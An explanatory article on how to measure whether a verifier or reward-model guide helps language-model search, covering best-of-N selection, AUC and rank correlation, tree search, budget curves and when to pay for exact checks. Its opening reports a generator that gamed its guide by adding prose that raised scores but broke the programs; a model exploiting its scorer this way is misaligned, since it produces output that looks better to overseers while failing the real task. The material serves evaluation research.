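*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) shows how a guide can fail when the generator's outputs change. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model, solved grade-school word problems by writing short Python programs. The same model also served as the guide, and when given a correct and an incorrect program, it scored the correct one higher 62 percent of the time. In one experiment, the generator rewrote its programs over several rounds and the guide chose which version to keep. The generator began adding explanations in ordinary language, which raised the score but stopped the programs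 from running. Accuracy was 10.2 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for a single attempt without a guide.

### Equal accuracy, different results

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions, half of them correct, and two guides sort them into three levels.

| Guide's score | Solutions | Correct according to an exact check, guide A | Correct according to an exact check, guide B |
|---|---|---|---|
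| Excellent | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Good | 400 | 305 | 380 |
| Bad | 500 | 100 | 100 |

If "excellent" and "good" count as accepting a solution, both guides classify 80 percent of the solutions correctly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for how often the highest-scored of *N* candidates is correct. It multiplies the probability that the highest score falls at each level by the share of solutions at that level that are correct, then adds up the results. With 4 candidates, the one selected is correct 79 percent of the time under guide A and 65 percent under guide B. With 32, the figures are 94 percent and 23 percent.

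As *N* grows, the result approaches the share of top-scoring outputs that are correct, which is 95 percent for A and 20 percent for B. A test therefore needs enough top-scoring outputs to measure this share. If only 1 percent of outputs get top scores, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, which is too few.

### Comparing outputs for the same problem

A common alternative to accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on the acceptance threshold. The AUC is 0.82 for guide A and 0.74 for guide B, so it separates them, but the gap greatly understates how much they differ in best-of-32.

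The AUC is misleading if it is computed over outputs for different problems. Suppose a generator solves an easy problem 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time. If the guide scores every output for the easy problem 0.9 and every output for the hard one 0.1, its AUC over all outputs is 0.90, yet it cannot choose between two solutions to the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Iyengar measured a guide's AUC as 0.79 over all tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

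Even an average of within-problem results can hide failures. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) computed a separate AUC for each problem. The average was 0.87 on competitive programming, where the guide beat chance on 96 percent of the problems. It was 0.60 on competition mathematics, where the guide did no better than chance on 30 percent of the problems.

Another weakness of average-error measures is that they depend on how often the generator succeeds. The Brier score, for example, is the mean squared difference between the guide's score and the result, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reports a guide with a Brier score of 0.089 on easy mathematics problems and 0.203 on hard ones. But the generator was right 92.2 percent of the time on the easy problems,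 so a guide that gave every solution 0.922 would have had a Brier score of about 0.072, better than the real guide's, despite having no information about individual solutions.

### Rank correlation

Greedy search uses only the order of the heuristic's values, so dividing them all by ten would make the error very large without changing the search. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, asked which measure predicts whether greedy search will work. They counted greedy search as failing when it expanded more nodes than A\* or weighted A\*.

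The table gives eight of their test problems. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities rank the nodes in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In city navigation, a route runs between places in different cities, and the number of links is how many nearby places or cities each place or city connects to.

| Problem | Greedy search | Average error (%) | Rank correlation with remaining cost | Rank correlation with remaining steps |
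|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Works | 29.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sliding tiles, every move costs 1 | Works | 33.4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| TopSpin, turning three disks | Works | 20.9 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| TopSpin, turning four disks | Fails | 20.3 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sliding tiles, cost is 1 / tile number | Fails | 29.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| City navigation, three links | Fails | 44.5 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| City navigation, four links | Fails | 37.4 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
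| City navigation, five links | Works | 31.2 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The average error doesn't separate successes from failures, and neither does the correlation with cost, since greedy search works at 0.52 and fails at 0.75. The correlation with the number of remaining steps separates them in every row but the last, where the heuristic orders nodes almost perfectly by cost. Steps matter because each expanded node adds to the search effort, regardless of the move's cost. With so few problems, the dividing line between 0.39 and 0.52 is only rough.

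In the earlier TopSpin example, a more accurate heuristic more than doubled greedy search's work. Wilt and Ruml's *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (2016) reports a far larger effect in the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper compared two admissible heuristics on a puzzle with 12 disks and four pegs. One counted the moves needed for the eight largest disks and ignored the rest. The other added to this count the moves needed for the four smallest, which brought the estimate closer to the true distance. The second heuristic cut A*'s work from 4.6 million to 2.2 million expansions but raised greedy search's from 771 to 36,023.

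Small disks often have to move away from their goal to let a large one pass. The more accurate heuristic penalises this, so the search first tries arrangements in which the small disks are already in place. The simpler heuristic stays constant while the small disks move aside and falls when a large disk gets closer, so the search can reach the goal without ever moving to a state with a higher heuristic value.

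Wilt and Ruml also used rank correlation to design heuristics. For a sliding-tile puzzle, a program repeatedly changed which tiles the heuristic tracked, looking for a higher correlation with the remaining steps. Greedy search with the resulting heuristic needed 427 expansions, compared with an average of 17,641 for heuristics that tracked six tiles.

For a language model, the corresponding test is whether the guide orders partial outputs by how often the generator finishes them correctly. One version of rank correlation, Kendall's, is directly related to selection error. Without ties, it equals

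1 − 2 × (selection error).

A guide that prefers the worse of two candidates 35 percent of the time has a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30. This measure counts every pair equally, so, like the AUC, it can be high even when the guide often misranks the top-scoring candidates.

### How accurate must a guide be for tree search?

Chen and colleagues tried to find how accurate a guide must be for tree search to be worthwhile. They compared tree search with re-ranking, another name for best-of-*N*, on word problems and on translating questions into database queries. To simulate guides of different quality, they computed a score *s* from the known answer and, with a fixed probability, replaced it with 1 − *s*. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the guide was right at most 80 percent of the time and overtook it at about 90 percent.

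One likely reason is that a tree search uses the guide repeatedly. Over five independent choices, raising the guide's accuracy on each from 80 to 90 percent increases the chance of getting all five right from 33 to 59 percent.

Results with real guides did not confirm the threshold. On Spider, one of the two sets of database questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the correct query in 90.0 percent of test pairs when given the results of running the queries. With this guide, tree search solved 66.0 percent of the questions and re-ranking solved 67.0 percent. Even with a perfect simulated guide, tree search solved only 76.2 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for re-ranking. The simulated guides made random errors, so the search could recover from a mistake when the guide scored a similar program later, whereas a real guide tends to repeat its mistakes. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times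 as long as re-ranking.

These results come from 2023 models and one form of tree search, in which the generator completed each partial program before the guide scored it. Other search methods can gain more from an imperfect guide. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026), beam search solved 51.8 percent of the test problems with 64 calls to the guide, compared with 42.4 percent for best-of-64. The 90 percent figure is therefore a reason for caution with tree search, but not a general requirement for guides.

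### Budget curves

A more direct test is to run the search at several budgets and plot true accuracy against total computation, including the guide's. The baseline should use the same total computation without a guide. If answers can be checked exactly when the system is in use, the baseline is the chance that repeated sampling produces at least one correct answer. Otherwise, it is the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples.

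For best-of-*N*, one set of outputs gives the whole curve. Suppose a developer has *M* scored outputs for a problem, sorted from the highest score down. If the procedure drew *N* of them at random, the output in place *j* would be the highest-scored one with probability

C(M − j, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding these probabilities over the correct outputs gives the accuracy for every *N* up to *M*. Beam search and tree search need a new run at each budget, because the budget changes which outputs they produce.

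A curve that falls at large budgets indicates that the guide's highest scores are unreliable, as with guide B. A curve that levels off while repeated sampling keeps finding more correct answers indicates that the guide can't identify them. If repeated sampling also levels off, the generator is the limit. The point where the curve crosses the baseline is the largest budget at which guidance is worth the compute it uses.

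The height at which the curve levels off is easy to calculate when the guide only accepts or rejects outputs and the procedure submits a random accepted one. Suppose 30 percent of the outputs are correct, and the guide accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 24 correct and 14 wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 24/38, or 63 percent, even though 16 attempts include at least one correct output 99.7 percent of the time.

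With few attempts, the same guide can lower accuracy by rejecting correct outputs. In this example, it lowers accuracy from 30 to 24 percent with a single attempt. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt reduced the share of fixed bugs from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

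Extending a curve beyond the measured budgets is risky, so a developer who plans to use 256 candidates should measure at 256. Iyengar fitted a standard growth curve to 32 outputs per problem and used it to predict accuracy with up to 8,192. The fitted curve kept rising after the true curve had levelled off. Its predictions were wrong by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for a formula that includes the guide's error rates. These figures come from simulations. In a test where a real guide picked the highest-scoring output, the growth curve predicted accuracy better than the formula did.

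Separate curves for easy and hard problems are also useful. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that a learned verifier reduced the selection error of majority voting from 24.7 to 3.1 percent on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Where most of the generator's answers were correct, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier did not improve on it.

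### When to pay for a better check

Many tasks have an exact check, such as a long set of software tests or an expert's review, that takes too long to use on every output. For these tasks, a developer can use the guide to decide which outputs to check.

Kiyani and colleagues allow three actions: accept the output, reject it, or run the check and follow its result. Suppose a check adds a loss of 1 and each wrong decision adds a loss of 4. If the guide's score *w* is the true probability that the output is correct, the expected loss is 4(1 − w) for accepting and 4w for rejecting. Rejecting is best below 0.25, accepting is best above 0.75, and checking is best in between. They prove that the best policy always has two such thresholds if the guide is calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 0.7 are correct 70 percent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't reduce the number of checks, because a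 calibrated guide may score every output 0.5, and then every output is checked. The scores also have to be close to 0 or 1 often enough.

Real guides are seldom calibrated, so the algorithm adjusts its thresholds as it runs. The developer chooses a target, such as accepting at most 5 percent of wrong outputs without a check. Whenever a check finds a wrong output, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the output scored above it and lowers the threshold by a nineteenth as much if the output scored below it, apart from a correction for how often each kind of output gets checked. The increases and decreases balance when 5 percent of wrong outputs score above the threshold. The algorithm also checks a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject unchecked, because it has no other way to discover its mistakes.

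The guarantee requires no assumptions about the guide or the order of the problems, but it allows the error rate to exceed the target by some margin. The margin is 35 percentage points with 1,000 wrong outputs, random checks on 10 percent of the confident decisions, a step size of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. It falls to 3 points with 100,000 wrong outputs. In the experiments, the error rates were much closer to their targets, within one point for a 5 percent target on mathematics. A low error rate among wrong outputs doesn't make the accepted outputs reliable if most of the generator's outputs are wrong.

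On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move solved 44.2 percent with 5.32 compute-intensive checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 checks, and the guide alone solved 33.6 percent. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the guide's scores were less decisive, the algorithm reached 60 percent with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8.

Dughmi and colleagues study a stricter case, in which the search may stop only when an output passes the exact check. Each new output costs a fixed amount to generate and score, and each check costs another. If the expected cost of carrying on without the current output is *J*, a check that passes with probability *p* saves p × J on average. It is therefore worth paying for if

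p > (cost of a check) / J.

Suppose generating an output takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 10. One output in ten gets a high score and passes half the time, while the others pass 2 percent of the time. Checking only high-scoring outputs takes an average of 20 outputs and 2 checks per success, or 40 units of work. An output is therefore worth checking only if its chance of passing is above 10/40, or 25 percent, so the search should ignore low-scoring outputs. Checking everything would take about 162 units per success.

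This rule requires the pass rate at every score, which a developer doesn't know for a new problem. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, instead works in rounds with growing budgets. Each round generates new outputs, ranks them together with the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, and checks those with the highest scores. If higher scores are never less likely to pass, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible. Some such assumption is necessary, because otherwise the correct outputs could be at any score. Guide B violates this assumption, and ADAP would start by checking the outputs that guide B wrongly scored as excellent.

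A factor of 154 is too large to be useful for planning, but ADAP did much better in experiments. With each check counted as ten outputs, the smallest-budget fixed plan that solved every problem used 2.9 times as much as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. A fixed plan with ADAP's average budget succeeded in 74 percent of trials in mathematics and 88 percent in programming. The experiments left out problems that the generator had failed to solve in 512 attempts. ADAP would continue indefinitely on such problems, so a developer has to set a limit.

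Repeating a low-compute check is a poor substitute for an exact one if the repeated checks make the same errors. Iyengar compared one language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls to a pool of eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the extra calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. On MATH-500 they made almost no difference, because at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

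### A worked procedure

Suppose a developer has a guide, a generator and 300 problems with exact checks.

1. Set aside 150 problems. For each of the others, generate 64 outputs with the settings planned for use, score them with the guide and check them all. This gives 9,600 labelled outputs.

2. Calculate the AUC separately for each problem that has both correct and wrong outputs, and look at the whole range of results. Then measure how often the highest-scored output is correct. If these are much less reliable than outputs with slightly lower scores, large values of *N* will do harm.

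3. If the guide will also steer partial outputs, run some trial searches and collect about 50 points where it had to choose among four candidates. Have the generator finish each candidate 16 times, which takes 3,200 endings, and compare the guide's order with the success rates. These rates are imprecise, with a standard error of up to 0.125, so count only pairs that differ by at least 0.35.

4. Draw the budget curves for best-of-*N*, the planned search and the unguided baseline. Where guidance falls short, check whether the generator failed to produce a correct candidate or the guide discarded it, and whether some feature is more common in the selected outputs than in the rest.

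5. Choose one method and budget, then test them once on the 150 problems set aside. Suppose guided search solves 96 and a majority vote solves 84. If 21 problems were solved only with guidance and 9 only by voting, the difference is 12 problems with a standard error of about √30, or 5.5. That is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but a difference of 5 problems would not be. Iyengar tested a more elaborate version of this approach and, with a suitable model of the guide's errors, came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

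6. Repeat the measurements when the generator changes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, incomplete tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. With learned guides, a new threshold may be enough. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one at a fixed threshold. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.
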